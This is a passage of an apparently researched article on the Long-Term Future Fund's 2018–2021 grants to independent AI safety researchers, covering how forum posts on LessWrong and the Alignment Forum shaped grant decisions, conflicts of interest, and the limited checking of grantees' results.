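# LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts as the product of AI safety grants

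## The fund, the two forums and what the grants paid for

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Alignment, the most technical part of the field, is the study of how to build systems that do what their makers intend. Most of these researchers work for universities, companies or research institutes. From 2019, a charity fund also paid individuals to do such research on their own, and they posted much of their public work on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, without going through a journal.

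The Long-Term Future Fund was a charity that pooled donations, and a small committee chose grants meant to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, many of them related to AI. It belonged to EA Funds, a donation platform of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Its managers announced on 11 August 2026 that they were closing it (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). By then it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). Under the plan in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million of the remaining money goes to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund makes early-stage grants for work on advanced AI, typically of $10,000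 to $150,000 (EA Funds, *Transformative AI Fund*).

### From one manager to a committee

Until late 2018 Nick Beckstead, who also worked at the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, ran the fund alone, and his grants went mostly to established organisations. In his last round, described in *July 2018* (Beckstead, 2018), he divided about $917,000 among four of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, got $488,994. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, got $174,021, and the rest went to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), then the fund's legal home, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Beckstead suggested that they use the money to save their employees' time, for instance through childcare subsidies, because he thought a lack of funds held them back much less than it once had. At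 least one grantee, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, was brand new when it received its grant of $14,838, as EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017) shows.

Matt Fallshaw chaired the committee that followed, with Helen Toner, Oliver Habryka, Matt Wage and Alex Zhu as members, and Beckstead stayed on as an adviser. *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* explains that several people could put more hours into each decision, publish fuller explanations and know more potential applicants than one manager could. Fallshaw left in mid-2019 and Wage became chair, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes to EA Funds management teams (June 2019)* (2019).

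Two of the five had ties to the forums. Fallshaw had helped develop and host the original LessWrong. Habryka worked on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum while he was a fund manager, and he drafted his long write-ups of April and August 2019 with Ben Pace, a colleague there.

Anyone could give through the platform, but the fund relied heavily on a few large gifts. EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) reports that an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after about a month of applications for the April 2019 round, and that the committee then reopened applications for another two weeks. The donation equalled about four fifths of what the committee paid out in that round, which would probably have been much smaller without it. The fund later received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*), and support from Open Philanthropy (*EA Funds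 organisational update*).

### LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning and AI. Anyone can register, write posts of any length and comment on other people's posts, although moderators review newcomers' submissions. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users whose own writing has earned a lot of karma have more voting power, and any user can cast a "strong" vote, which counts for more than an ordinary one. A post's karma and age determine how prominently it appears on the front page. A high score means that regular readers of the site valued a post, whether or not any of them checked its argument line by line.

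The LessWrong team opened the Alignment Forum in 2018. Everyone can read it, but only members can post or comment there directly. The team admits people mainly on the strength of their earlier work on alignment, and members can then publish without an editor or referee reading the piece first. Whatever they post also appears on LessWrong, where the wider public can comment and vote. Members and moderators can also promote relevant writing by non-members from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. The forum keeps its own karma count, based on its members' votes.

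### Prizes for alignment writing, 2017 to 2019

People had paid for alignment writing before the fund did. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for publicly posted work that advanced the understanding of alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, funded the prize, and no organisation backed it. Entries had no minimum length, but they had to contain novel ideas and first appear online between 3 November and 31 December 2017.

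The contest ran for four rounds. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists payments of $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000, totalling $60,000 (the $50,000 total in the same entry appears to be a mistake). Seventeen entries won, so the average award was about $3,500. The number of entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, then 12, then 10. The organisers thought the prize lacked prestige, and running it took more time than they could easily spare.

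Winning work did not have to be a blog post. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the first prize of $5,000 to an academic paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward. Slepnev reported in *Announcement* that the fourth round had two first prizes of $7,500. One went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts on how to reason about an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The other went to Alex Turner for work on penalising an AI system's side effects. Turner had been an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and CHAI (2019) announced his win on 20 January 2019, two months before the payout date of his first grant from the fund.

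The prize is the clearest early case of money being paid for a piece of alignment writing. Authors worked at their own expense, and the judges rewarded finished texts. The average award was $3,500, too little to live on for long. The fund's grants, by contrast, were paid before the work was done and mostly covered the recipients' time.

### The first four rounds

The new committee's first round was small and hurried, paying out $95,500. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists grants to a summer school and an "unconference" on AI safety, a forecasting project, MIRI, and Ought, a non-profit that tests alignment ideas in real applications. No individual received money for their own AI research. But Zhu, Toner and colleagues (2018), in *November 2018*, counted more than 50 applications from smaller projects and would have liked to give those projects about $250,000.

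Support for individual researchers therefore dates from the next round, which paid out $875,150 in March 2019 and which the fund labelled April. Five people received $30,000 each for AI research of their own:

- Alex Turner, a doctoral student with a teaching assistantship, wanted to spend more of his time on alignment. He had already proposed a measure of how much an agent changes its environment. He now planned to work on "mild optimization", meaning systems that do not push a goal to extremes, and on "corrigibility", meaning systems that accept correction.
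- Nikhil Kunapuli proposed to study how organisms and ecosystems survive mutation, in order to understand how an AI system might explore safely and cope with unfamiliar conditions.
- Anand Srinivasan wanted a framework for proving what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally. The Go program AlphaGo was the example: it can represent patterns on a board, but nothing rich enough to amount to a plan for taking over.
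- David Girardo was looking for the basic mathematical elements of hierarchical abstraction, using type theory and category theory among other fields.
- Tegan McCaslin planned to work on AI forecasting and strategy, and would choose among projects after a few hours of pilot work on each.

Zhu described the projects of Kunapuli, Srinivasan and Girardo as deconfusion research, which is work done before any experiment or theorem to make unclear concepts precise enough to reason about. The five grants total $150,000, or 17% of the round. Three organisations, CFAR, MIRI and Ought, received $250,000 between them, and most of the rest went to forecasting platforms, workshops, videos and community projects.

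By the same standard, EA Funds' *August 2019* (2019) lists four qualifying grants. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ($30,000) and Alexander Siegenfeld ($20,000) worked on mathematical and conceptual questions, David Manheim ($30,000) on how states and companies bear on existential risk, and Jess Whittlestone ($75,080) on AI policy. For the November 2019 round, Habryka (2019) listed five. John Wentworth and Daniel Demski (not the Abram Demski of the prize) received $30,000 each for theoretical work on agents, and McCaslin received a second grant, of $40,000. Vojtěch Kovařík received $43,000 to spend a year moving from mathematics and game theory into AI safety. Joe Collman received $10,000 to study debate between AI systems as a safety method.

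| Round | Paid out | To individuals for their own AI research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $95,500 | $0 | 0% |
| April 2019 | $875,150 | $150,000 | 17% |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | $155,080 | 37% |
| November 2019 | $466,000 | $153,000 | 33% |
| All four | $1,852,347 | $458,080 | 25% |

(The November 2019 announcement also contains a total of $471,000, but its grants add up to $466,000.)

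The share varies because the rounds differed in size, while the amount for individual AI research stayed at roughly $150,000 in each round of 2019. Deciding which grants count as individual AI research is partly a matter of judgment. Kovařík's, Collman's and Whittlestone's grants were partly for training. The overall share rises to 29% if three grants purely for study and a top-up to a doctoral stipend also count, and falls to 15% if only technical alignment research counts, which excludes forecasting, strategy and policy. On any of these counts, independent researchers received much less of the fund's money than the organisations, events and other projects it supported.

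Zhu expected Gietelink Oldenziel's $30,000 to last about a year and a half, while Manheim requested the same amount for two to three months of work.

### What a grantee owed

On paper, the grants required very little of the grantees. In the April 2019 report from EA Funds, Habryka introduced his own write-ups, including those for Turner's and McCaslin's grants, by explaining that when he wrote about how he hoped a grantee would use the money, he was clarifying his reasoning and did not mean to bind anyone. Grantees only had to spend the money "in some fashion" on the project in their application and meet any legal conditions CEA added. Zhu, who wrote up the other three research grants of that round, said that MIRI researchers would assess the work but named no product that the grantees had to deliver.

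CEA had to approve the committee's recommendations, and in the same round it turned down a $20,000 grant for work on burnout because the request did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The restriction to the proposed project was looser than it sounds. Habryka was not excited about Manheim's proposed project and told him to feel free to work on whatever he thought best.

Applicants did say what they hoped to produce. Turner aimed for publishable material for his thesis. Siegenfeld planned a paper, and Demski meant to spend his first months working with collaborators to finish a paper on the foundations of decision theory. Some of the most definite promises came from outside AI. Jaspreet Pannu, who received $18,000 in November 2019 to study antiviral drugs, intended to turn an internal report into two peer-reviewed publications.

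None of the one-line project descriptions in the three rounds of 2019 mentions a forum post. The longer write-ups of the ten technical alignment grants do not name posts as the intended output either, even for Wentworth, whose Alignment Forum posts were a main reason for his grant. Applicants who mention posts or votes use them as measures of progress. Ozzie Gooen, who received $70,000 in April 2019 to build forecasting software, listed LessWrong upvotes among his short-term indicators. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, tracked their teams' output, which by August 2019 included two conference papers, several pieces of software and about ten blog posts.

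A deliverable is a product that someone has agreed to hand over in return for money. The forum posts that came out of these grants were not deliverables in this sense, and the planned papers probably were not either, since an applicant's stated plan is weaker than a condition of payment. A private agreement with CEA may have required some kind of report, but the write-ups mention no such requirement and no penalty for a grantee who published nothing.

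The only pressure came from the prospect of a second grant. Habryka had funded McCaslin in April without reading much of her research, and he warned that if she applied again in six months for more solo work, he would want to spend far more time on her output. She did apply again, and according to Habryka, she sent the committee early drafts on long-range technological forecasting and on how evolution compares with deep learning as an optimisation process. She had not yet published the second draft when the fund awarded her the $40,000.

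## How forum writing helped applicants win grants

Some applicants had already written forum posts, and the managers used those posts to judge people they had little time to vet. In the April 2019 round, the five managers, most of whom had another full-time job, reviewed almost 100 applications in about a month.

### The April 2019 selection

Habryka described the procedure in the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement (2019). Each manager and the two advisers, Nick Beckstead and Jonas Vollmer, could first score every application from −5 to +5 in a spreadsheet. They scored mostly independently and abstained where they had a conflict of interest. The managers then discussed by video every application that had at least one supporter. Between these meetings they talked to some of the applicants and contacted references, and Habryka discussed the harder disagreements with colleagues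 one at a time. Many scores changed as a result. Almost every application that passed this process had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3.

Some managers were unhappy with this, and Habryka agreed that it leaned too far towards consensus. The top scores often went to applications that everyone thought vaguely good and nobody was excited about. So in the second half of the month the managers tried budgets. Each proposed how to spend 15% of the available money and how to spend 45% of it. Grants within a manager's 15% went through mostly at that manager's discretion, unless a colleague vetoed them. The managers then added grants from the 45% proposals until the money ran out. If no two of the five managers picked the same grants, the 15% shares alone could have covered three quarters of the budget.

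The two methods gave nearly the same list. Using budgets added one grant and removed another, and the managers chose that version. Under this method, one convinced manager could get an application funded, so what that manager took as evidence mattered a good deal.

### What it cost to vet a stranger

Habryka estimated that an applicant the managers knew only from the application took at least 5 extra hours to assess, and often 10. Someone had to get in touch, hold interviews, collect testimonials and think the case through. He expected the average grant to do more harm than good without that work. He put the extra work for the whole round at 250 to 500 hours, on top of the 80 or so the managers were already spending. Even with early screening, he thought it would take about two people working full-time for the month.

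The managers vetted some strangers, but they also turned down people with good plans because nobody had time to find out whether the applicants could carry them out. Habryka thought this was probably why the April grants skewed towards people the managers had already had some contact with.

Several commenters disliked this. One wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker, or otherwise knowing one, was not key to getting a grant. Another suggested judging proposals blind or scoring applicants' past achievements in a structured way, and thought it reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to give away nearly $1 million. Habryka answered that very few people had both a record of good judgement in this area and no other full-time job.

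He also denied that applicants needed to know a manager in person. He had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 grantees he wrote up. He said that recommendations from people he trusted mattered a lot, and so did good judgement shown in public discussions, for example on LessWrong or the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

Posts give a fund evidence for little effort because the applicant has already done the work. A manager can read several in an hour, or may have read them long before the application arrives, and the comments show what other readers thought. Posts also get around a weakness of interviews, which Habryka found adversarial because the applicant is trying to seem competent while the manager is trying to find out the truth. He thought he learned much more from working on a problem with someone for a few hours. A post is closer to that kind of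 work sample, at least if the author did not write it with a grant in mind. Posts can also help applicants who have never met anyone in the managers' circles.

### Four grants

Habryka wrote up four grants in 2019, worth $100,000 in total, in which public writing clearly counted in the applicant's favour, though not always in the same way.

Habryka liked how Alex Turner had learned the subject. Turner read many mathematics textbooks relevant to alignment, reviewed them on LessWrong and asked readers what he should study. He started on open problems long before he had covered the usually recommended background, and he wrote up his ideas early to get feedback. This soon led to his impact measure, which measures how much an agent changes its environment. In his example, a machine built to make paperclips would make only a few thousand if it had a good impact measure. Habryka wanted many others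 to work like this, and looked forward to the fund paying people who did.

In the April report from EA Funds, Habryka judged that impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on what he saw as the core problems of alignment, and he had talked to other researchers who agreed. He worried that a grant might draw attention away from better approaches. But some researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about Turner's work, and he thought that without them he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one of $30,000. Habryka credited Turner's method because of the posts, but mostly deferred to these researchers on the value of the results.

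Public writing mattered more for David Manheim, who also received $30,000. Habryka expected little from academic research on international relations, the area of Manheim's project, and supported him because he trusted his judgement. He gave several reasons for that trust:

- Manheim had seen a very terse post by Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it, and had turned the idea into a paper with him.
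- He had a doctorate from the RAND Corporation's graduate programme and worked with research teams on biological risk.
- He had done well in forecasting, and people he had mentored spoke well of him.
- He wrote interesting comments and posts on LessWrong and elsewhere.

Habryka wrote in the August report from EA Funds that he probably would not have recommended the grant without Manheim's record of public discussion, and that he would hesitate to recommend another if Manheim suddenly stopped taking part. This comes close to asking for posts in return for money, although it puts no condition on this grant.

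Habryka's reason was the secrecy among specialists in biological risk, who had often been unwilling to tell him what had convinced them that the risk was serious. He feared that people in the field had come to agree simply by copying one another's conclusions. Manheim's project extended earlier work on biological weapons, but he set out his reasoning where others could argue with it.

Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate, received $10,000 to improve his machine learning skills. He had co-written a paper on mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system which itself searches for ways to reach a goal that differs from the one it was trained on. Habryka thought the paper was probably the second most important piece of writing on alignment in the previous 12 months, after *Embedded Agency*. He did not know exactly what Skalse had contributed, but believed that all the authors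 except Garrabrant, who supervised, had put in significant effort. The paper also came out as a series of blog posts, which he found made it a lot more accessible. But he was mainly impressed by the ideas, which had cleared up his own thinking about systems such as AlphaGo, and he had seen other researchers refer to the paper with approval.

John Wentworth had been posting often on the Alignment Forum, and several leading researchers had replied with substantive and favourable comments. Habryka called this one of the main reasons for Wentworth's $30,000 grant. The comments were in effect public references, which a manager could read without asking anyone. Wentworth also had ordinary references. Researchers at a MIRI summer programme he attended were excited about the directions he proposed, and several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. It is hard to say whether the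 posts would have been enough without these references.

### The posters who did not apply

Most individual AI researchers did not get their 2019 grants through forum writing. In April and August, Alex Zhu recommended grants totaling $140,000 for five of them. He did so because he thought well of their ideas after talking to them and, in three cases, because people at MIRI did too. His write-ups do not cite any posts. Turner and Manheim received a total of $60,000 in the same two rounds.

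A commenter on the August announcement on the EA Forum wrote that most of the people with grants for independent AI safety research seemed to have little or no online presence, and that Turner and Manheim were the only exceptions the commenter knew of. The commenter would have been most excited to fund people who wrote interesting posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong, such as John Wentworth, Steve Byrnes, Ofer G., Morgan Sinclaire and Evan Hubinger. Such people may not have been applying, or the less visible researchers may have been better, had stronger credentials, or met the managers offline.

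Habryka thought the main reason was that active online contributors were not applying. He said he was usually quite excited when one did, but the fund had received relatively few such applications. Some of the grants came about because Zhu had spent a lot of time getting to know people interested in alignment. Habryka added that he might also disagree with the commenter about which online contributions were a sign of competence.

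One of the five people on the commenter's list also replied. This person had applied once, with little effort and before posting anything publicly, and the fund had rejected the application. They were now preparing a more serious application but still had no references, because they knew few people in the field. Writing posts was one of the best ways to get feedback, but it was slow and laborious. Posts that a manager can read easily can therefore take an applicant a lot of work to write, and the people who most need a public record may be those with no colleagues to help them build one.

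Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, gave a different explanation. He wrote that most people in the field posted little or nothing on the two forums, and that those at private research retreats or places like MIRI were on average better than those who posted about AI safety on LessWrong. If he was right, a fund that chose mainly from the forums would miss many of the best candidates. The original commenter replied that private events were hard to get into without invitations or money for travel.

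The fund gave Wentworth his grant in the next round, which lends some support to Habryka's explanation. But this is a single case, and Habryka did not say how many active posters had applied and been rejected.

### A manager who also ran the forum

Kulveit also mentioned that he expected Habryka to be biased in favour of people who liked to interact with LessWrong. This was an obvious concern because Habryka and Pace both worked on the forums. The two divided the grants between them, drafted the write-ups separately, and revised them until they matched Habryka's thinking. If researchers learn that good posts can lead to a grant, more of them will post, and the sites will benefit. People who work on a forum every day also tend to know its regulars and like their style of argument, so both the benefit to the sites and this familiarity could bias them even if they act in good faith.

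The fund handled conflicts of interest informally in 2019. Habryka explained under the August announcement that a manager with a possible conflict described it in the spreadsheet, and the others considered whether that manager should withdraw from the vote. Up to then, they had always agreed with the manager's own view on whether to withdraw. Any manager could veto a grant. If the vote of someone with a possible conflict had affected the outcome, the managers disclosed the conflict in the write-up, and sometimes a second manager added an independent opinion.

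The August report contains three such disclosures, all by Zhu. Stag Lynn received $23,000 to build his technical skills. He was living with Zhu and doing odd jobs for him when the fund made the grant, so Habryka added his own assessment. Zhu had once shared a house with the head of Roam Research, a software company that received $10,000, and had been friends with Alexander Siegenfeld since they were undergraduates.

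These disclosures cover personal ties, but Habryka's potential conflict came from his work on the forums. Any reader could see that Pace had contributed to the write-ups and that he and Habryka both worked on the forums. But the write-ups for Manheim and Skalse have no conflict note, although both cite the applicant's writing on LessWrong or elsewhere online as a strength. A recusal rule would not have helped much, because Habryka would have had to withdraw whenever an applicant had a good record on the forums, and he was the manager best placed to judge such a record.

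The decisions suggest that any bias had limited effect. Habryka would not back Turner on his own opinion alone, and few of the researchers funded in the first rounds were regular posters. Other managers also valued Wentworth's work. When he applied for another $35,000 in spring 2021, four of the six managers gave him the highest possible score, one scored him a little lower, and one did not score him.

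### From Adam Shimi to the new fund

By then the committee had changed. Asya Bergal chaired it, Adam Gleave and Habryka were the other regular members, and three guest managers helped, including Evan Hubinger, whom the 2019 commenter had wanted to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists new grants to Turner ($30,000), Manheim ($80,000) and Wentworth. It also lists $2,491 for Marc-Everin Carauleanu to write a "paper/blog post" on what evolution and cognition can teach alignment researchers. Unlike the 2019 project descriptions, this one includes a post as a planned product. The grant was below the fund's 2019 minimum of $10,000.

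Forum writing mattered most in that round for a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi, which funded a year of independent alignment research. Shimi had finished a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and had since written a number of posts on the Alignment Forum. Gleave, who wrote up the grant, particularly liked Shimi's review of the literature on goal-directedness, the question of what it means for a system to pursue a goal. He considered it a good example of distillation, work that explains and organises existing research, and thought universities and the big AI companies reward such work too little.

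Shimi also had peer-reviewed papers, including one at a leading conference in his old field. Gleave worried that other researchers had cited Shimi's work only six times. But he did not know that field well enough to judge the papers, so he relied mainly on his impression of Shimi's recent writing on AI, which was unreviewed but which he could assess. Gleave did not work on the forums, so Habryka's interest in them cannot explain the choice.

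Posts alone were not enough here either. Gleave applied a fairly high bar to long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. It helped that Shimi had research experience from his doctorate, was looking for a permanent job, which the pandemic had made harder to find, and was being mentored by Hubinger for about an hour a week. Because of that connection, Hubinger took no part in the vote or the final discussion. Habryka and Gleave likewise stayed out of the decision on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk. By 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund was listing such recusals at the top of the relevant write-up.

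Applicants could also get grants without being publicly named. The same round included $33,000 for an anonymous recipient to research how AI systems learn from human preferences. Outsiders cannot tell whether that person had ever posted anything.

The fund's successor is open to individuals and to new and existing organisations, and aims to take applications at any time. But its managers expect a lot of charitable money to arrive soon and think the field has too few organisations to use it, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. They may therefore be less interested in a lone researcher with good posts than the 2019 committee was. The managers plan to publish quarterly reports on what they fund and why.

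## How the fund and others checked the work

The managers checked much more before making a grant than after. When a commenter asked how they would follow up and what success would look like for each project, Habryka replied that he would like to follow up but nobody on the committee had time. He had thought about hiring someone half-time to keep in touch with grantees and help with the write-ups. For the time being, he would look closely at grantees' results when they applied for more money. He expected many to reapply, and thought he would evaluate their results better when a funding decision depended on it.

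The drawback is that researchers whose projects had failed had the least reason to reapply, so this check would tend to miss them.

### Assessment by MIRI

In the April 2019 report from EA Funds, Alex Zhu wrote that MIRI researchers would assess the three deconfusion projects, by Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo. He did not say when they would do this, what standard they would apply or who would see the result. MIRI does not appear to have published an assessment of any of the three.

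MIRI was a sensible choice in that its researchers did this kind of work, and few other people could have told a useful new concept from an empty one. MIRI's researchers might have caught a mathematical error or noticed that an idea wasn't new, but they were less likely to object to the whole approach, because it resembled their own.

The people who supported these grants were not entirely detached either. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a MIRI researcher, had recommended funding Girardo, and MIRI received $50,000 in the same round. Zhu had co-founded a software company with Srinivasan, and he backed each of the three men partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. A published assessment would have given donors evidence beyond Zhu's impressions.

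Zhu described similar arrangements for two grants in August. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel would report his progress to MIRI researchers and get their feedback. The researchers would also evaluate Alexander Siegenfeld's planned paper to help him decide what to do next. These arrangements are closer to supervision than to an audit. They could improve the research, but Zhu did not mention any report back to the fund.

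### What it took to get a second grant

Habryka applied his plan when Tegan McCaslin's grant came up for renewal. He had supported her first grant mainly because people in the field already knew her and because she needed time to find the right place after leaving AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting. Before supporting a second, he wanted to know how she chose her questions and how they related to forecasting AI progress.

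Eight months later, Habryka explained the $40,000 renewal in four sentences. He said that McCaslin had worked with other researchers he trusted, that he had received enough positive testimonials to be comfortable, and that he found her two unpublished drafts promising. He did not revisit how she chose her topics.

A check like this will usually catch someone who has done nothing, or whose colleagues think poorly of the work. It is less likely to catch a mistake in the argument, since only the people McCaslin had shown the drafts to could have pointed one out.

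Habryka also judged testimonials by how they were collected. Lynette Bye, a productivity coach who received $23,000 in August 2019, had about 60 on her website, none of which contained anything negative. Habryka thought they should hardly change his mind, since an unbiased sample would have included at least some complaints. He preferred another applicant's approach of asking people to write to the fund anonymously. In November the fund heard from clients of the therapist Damon Pourtahmaseb-Sasi through a channel he did not control, and Habryka treated their praise as key evidence for a $40,000 grant. Habryka did not explain how McCaslin's testimonials had reached him.

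AI Safety Camp, the training programme for new researchers, received three grants in 2019, worth $95,000 in total. In April, Habryka had heard good things from participants but was not sure he had seen significant results from earlier camps, and he wanted to talk to the organisers at greater length before any renewal. He expected to have at least six months to do this, but the organisers applied again in the next round and he did not find the time.

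Habryka recommended $41,000 anyway, and in the August report from EA Funds he called it the grant he was most uncertain about. The participants in the second camp had all produced something, such as an academic write-up or a code repository, which he considered a very positive sign. But no alignment researcher seemed to have commented on any of it. He thought this might be partly because of the format, since it takes a long time to work through somebody's code. He could not tell whether these beginners had received any feedback on their research directions, and he considered such feedback one of the most important things for people new to the field.

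After approving the grant, Habryka discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event, the Human Aligned AI Summer School, which shared organisers with the camp. He published the correction and admitted he had known even less than he thought. He had written that he would not fund another camp without investigating much more. Before the third grant, of $29,000, he contacted more past participants, and their replies were mostly positive. Former participants can judge whether they learned something and whether the event was well run, but they are poorly placed to judge whether their own research was any good, which was the question Habryka had left open in August.

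### Upvotes as a measure

Ozzie Gooen planned to judge his forecasting software in the short term by upvotes on LessWrong, user activity, and comments from researchers in effective altruism. He hoped to later set up a procedure for evaluating many projects, including his own.

Upvotes arrive within days and are free to collect, but they can show only that readers found a post about forecasting interesting, not that Gooen's application, Foretold, improved anyone's forecasts. Habryka's biggest worry was that people would not use Foretold. Gooen's previous product, a spreadsheet called Guesstimate in which every cell holds a probability distribution, was well made but had few users. A project can easily collect upvotes and still go unused, so user activity was the better of the two measures.

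### Sempere's review of the first two rounds

Gooen later worked on evaluation. At his suggestion, Nuño Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what the grants from November 2018 and April 2019 had produced. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee. By then, they had all had at least two years to produce something. He did not have their applications, so he compared what he found with the purpose stated in each grant's write-up, or with something of similar value if the plan had changed.

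| Sempere's rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, or 11 of 17 (65%) without the six with very little information available. Sempere wrote of "a 30 to 40% success rate", which part of him found disappointing, but did not show how he calculated it. He had excluded five other grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. If they are included in the total, the successes make up 39% of the grants and 33% of the money. He may have calculated his rate this way, but that would count grants he never evaluated as unsuccessful.

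The uncertainty is larger than these percentages suggest. The success rate would be 48% if all six obscure grants failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Those six grants were also larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others, so they account for more of the money than any other category.

Sempere was at first inclined to think that grantees with no online presence had failed. When he followed up on some of them, he found that they had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. Because two of his three searches were on forums, he could rate researchers who posted there, but might put equally productive ones who sent drafts to colleagues under "very little information".

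He worked alone, consulted few other people and deliberately kept the exercise quick. He kept most of the individual ratings private because a bad rating could hurt somebody who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he might be wrong. He showed the full version to some of the fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. He published two examples: Robert Miles, whose videos on alignment had gone from about 20,000 views each to 107,000, and a community centre in Moscow, for which he relied largely on the organiser's own account. Neither was a research grant, so readers cannot see how he judged theoretical work, or whether he did more than note that it existed.

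In the discussion that followed, Sempere said that most individuals with a research direction had done well as far as he could see, and that those who had not done well seemed to have had vaguer plans. He conceded that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed. Gooen, who had read the private version, found few surprises in it, since people who had done valuable work before the grant mostly went on to do more. The executive director of EA Funds wanted more reviews of this kind and suggested paying $2,000 for any that got more than 120 karma on the EA Forum, but admitted that people could game such a rule.

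### The complaint that nobody has to check

Critics of this system have a strong case. The manager who argued for a grant often later judged whether it had gone well, sometimes relying on the opinions of people in the same small circle. A grantee who published nothing risked little except the chance of a second grant. Readers could vote and comment on the work that grantees posted, but none of them had a duty to check the argument. The system never required anyone without a stake in the project to read the finished work and give an assessment that donors could see.

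In 2021 a commenter made a related argument to one of the fund's managers. Academic reviewers see the finished paper, whereas a fund sees only a plan. Reviewers also have more time, more readers and some very senior colleagues, while the fund's managers were relatively junior and had to cover an enormous subject. Reviewers still make serious mistakes, and the commenter cited a list of 34 cases in which they had rejected work that later won a Nobel Prize. A few fund managers would presumably do worse. They would also tend to fund whatever they expected other people to approve of, which would encourage herd behaviour.

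The commenter therefore wanted the fund to filter less, back anybody above a certain level of talent, support many perspectives and let people identify the good work in later discussion. But the argument also supports checking the work afterwards, because if proposals are so hard to judge, the fund would learn the most from the finished work.

The manager replied that the fund gave talent a lot of weight, and sometimes paid for a project it found less exciting in order to support a promising person. But the manager also argued that poor work lowers the quality of a field and attracts more poor work. The commenter doubted this, since people mostly forget bad papers. The manager thought new fields were different, because able people might find the existing work amateurish and stay away. The manager gave the example of cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, which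 mainstream scientists regard with great scepticism, but did not think most weak grants would do nearly as much damage.

Habryka had a similar worry about Alex Turner in 2019, fearing that impact measures might dilute the field with dubious philosophical assumptions. Such a worry justifies care in choosing whom to fund, but it doesn't justify leaving results unexamined, because a manager who believes that bad work drives good people away should want to know which grants produced it.

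*Review of Past Grants* (2024), a post on the EA Forum, revived the complaint with the case of a video game about the "stop button problem", the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. The fund had approved $100,000 for the game in July 2022, but almost two years later the critic could find no trace of it. The post also mentions independent researchers whose grants had not led to any published papers, though a search for papers alone would miss their forum posts. The manager who had evaluated the game agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect, and pointed out that money was abundant and good projects were scarce when it was made.

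### Big successes and bad metrics

Defenders of the fund often appeal to hits-based giving, the idea that a few very successful grants can make up for many failures. The successor fund's managers write in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that they expect most of their own grants to return little or nothing. Sempere acknowledged that the success rate he found might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter on his review thought the results were too good and that the managers should have taken more risk.

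Hits-based giving depends on a few very large successes, however, and Sempere's categories could not identify them. A grant that slightly beat expectations and one that changed the field would both count as "more successful than expected". Another commenter noted that nearly all the value could have come from a single grant. A reader of the 2024 post suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on an outside evaluator. For a fund that gave away $1 million a year, this would be $60,000 for three years of grants.

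Habryka had a more general reason for distrusting simple measures, which he explained in an August 2019 write-up on the Center for Applied Rationality. The managers had recommended $150,000 for the center before a private donor paid instead. His reason concerned legibility, which is how easily outsiders can see and measure what an organisation does. The term comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, and the standard example is that evenly spaced rows of spruce are easier to tax than a wild forest, even if the wild forest is more productive.

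The Against Malaria Foundation is highly legible because it buys and distributes bednets, which anyone can count. Habryka imagined a version of the charity whose staff could do whatever they thought best, from medical research to political campaigning. With nothing to count, evaluators would have to judge how well the staff thought. He believed that many organisations choose countable work because it is easier to raise money for, even when they could do more good another way. Rewarding a measure also attracts people who do well on it, whether or not they are consciously gaming it.

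The same could happen with forum posts. If the fund had paid by the post or by karma, researchers would have had a reason to split their results into more posts and write what regular readers already liked, which would have made the posts worse evidence.

Habryka did not take this view to its extreme. He thought that the Center for Applied Rationality was not legible enough, and that evidence that convinces people with different viewpoints also helps an organisation find out whether its work has any effect. His argument is best read as a case for judges who know the work well, but such judges need time, and the fund's managers had very little.

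### Shorter write-ups and private reports

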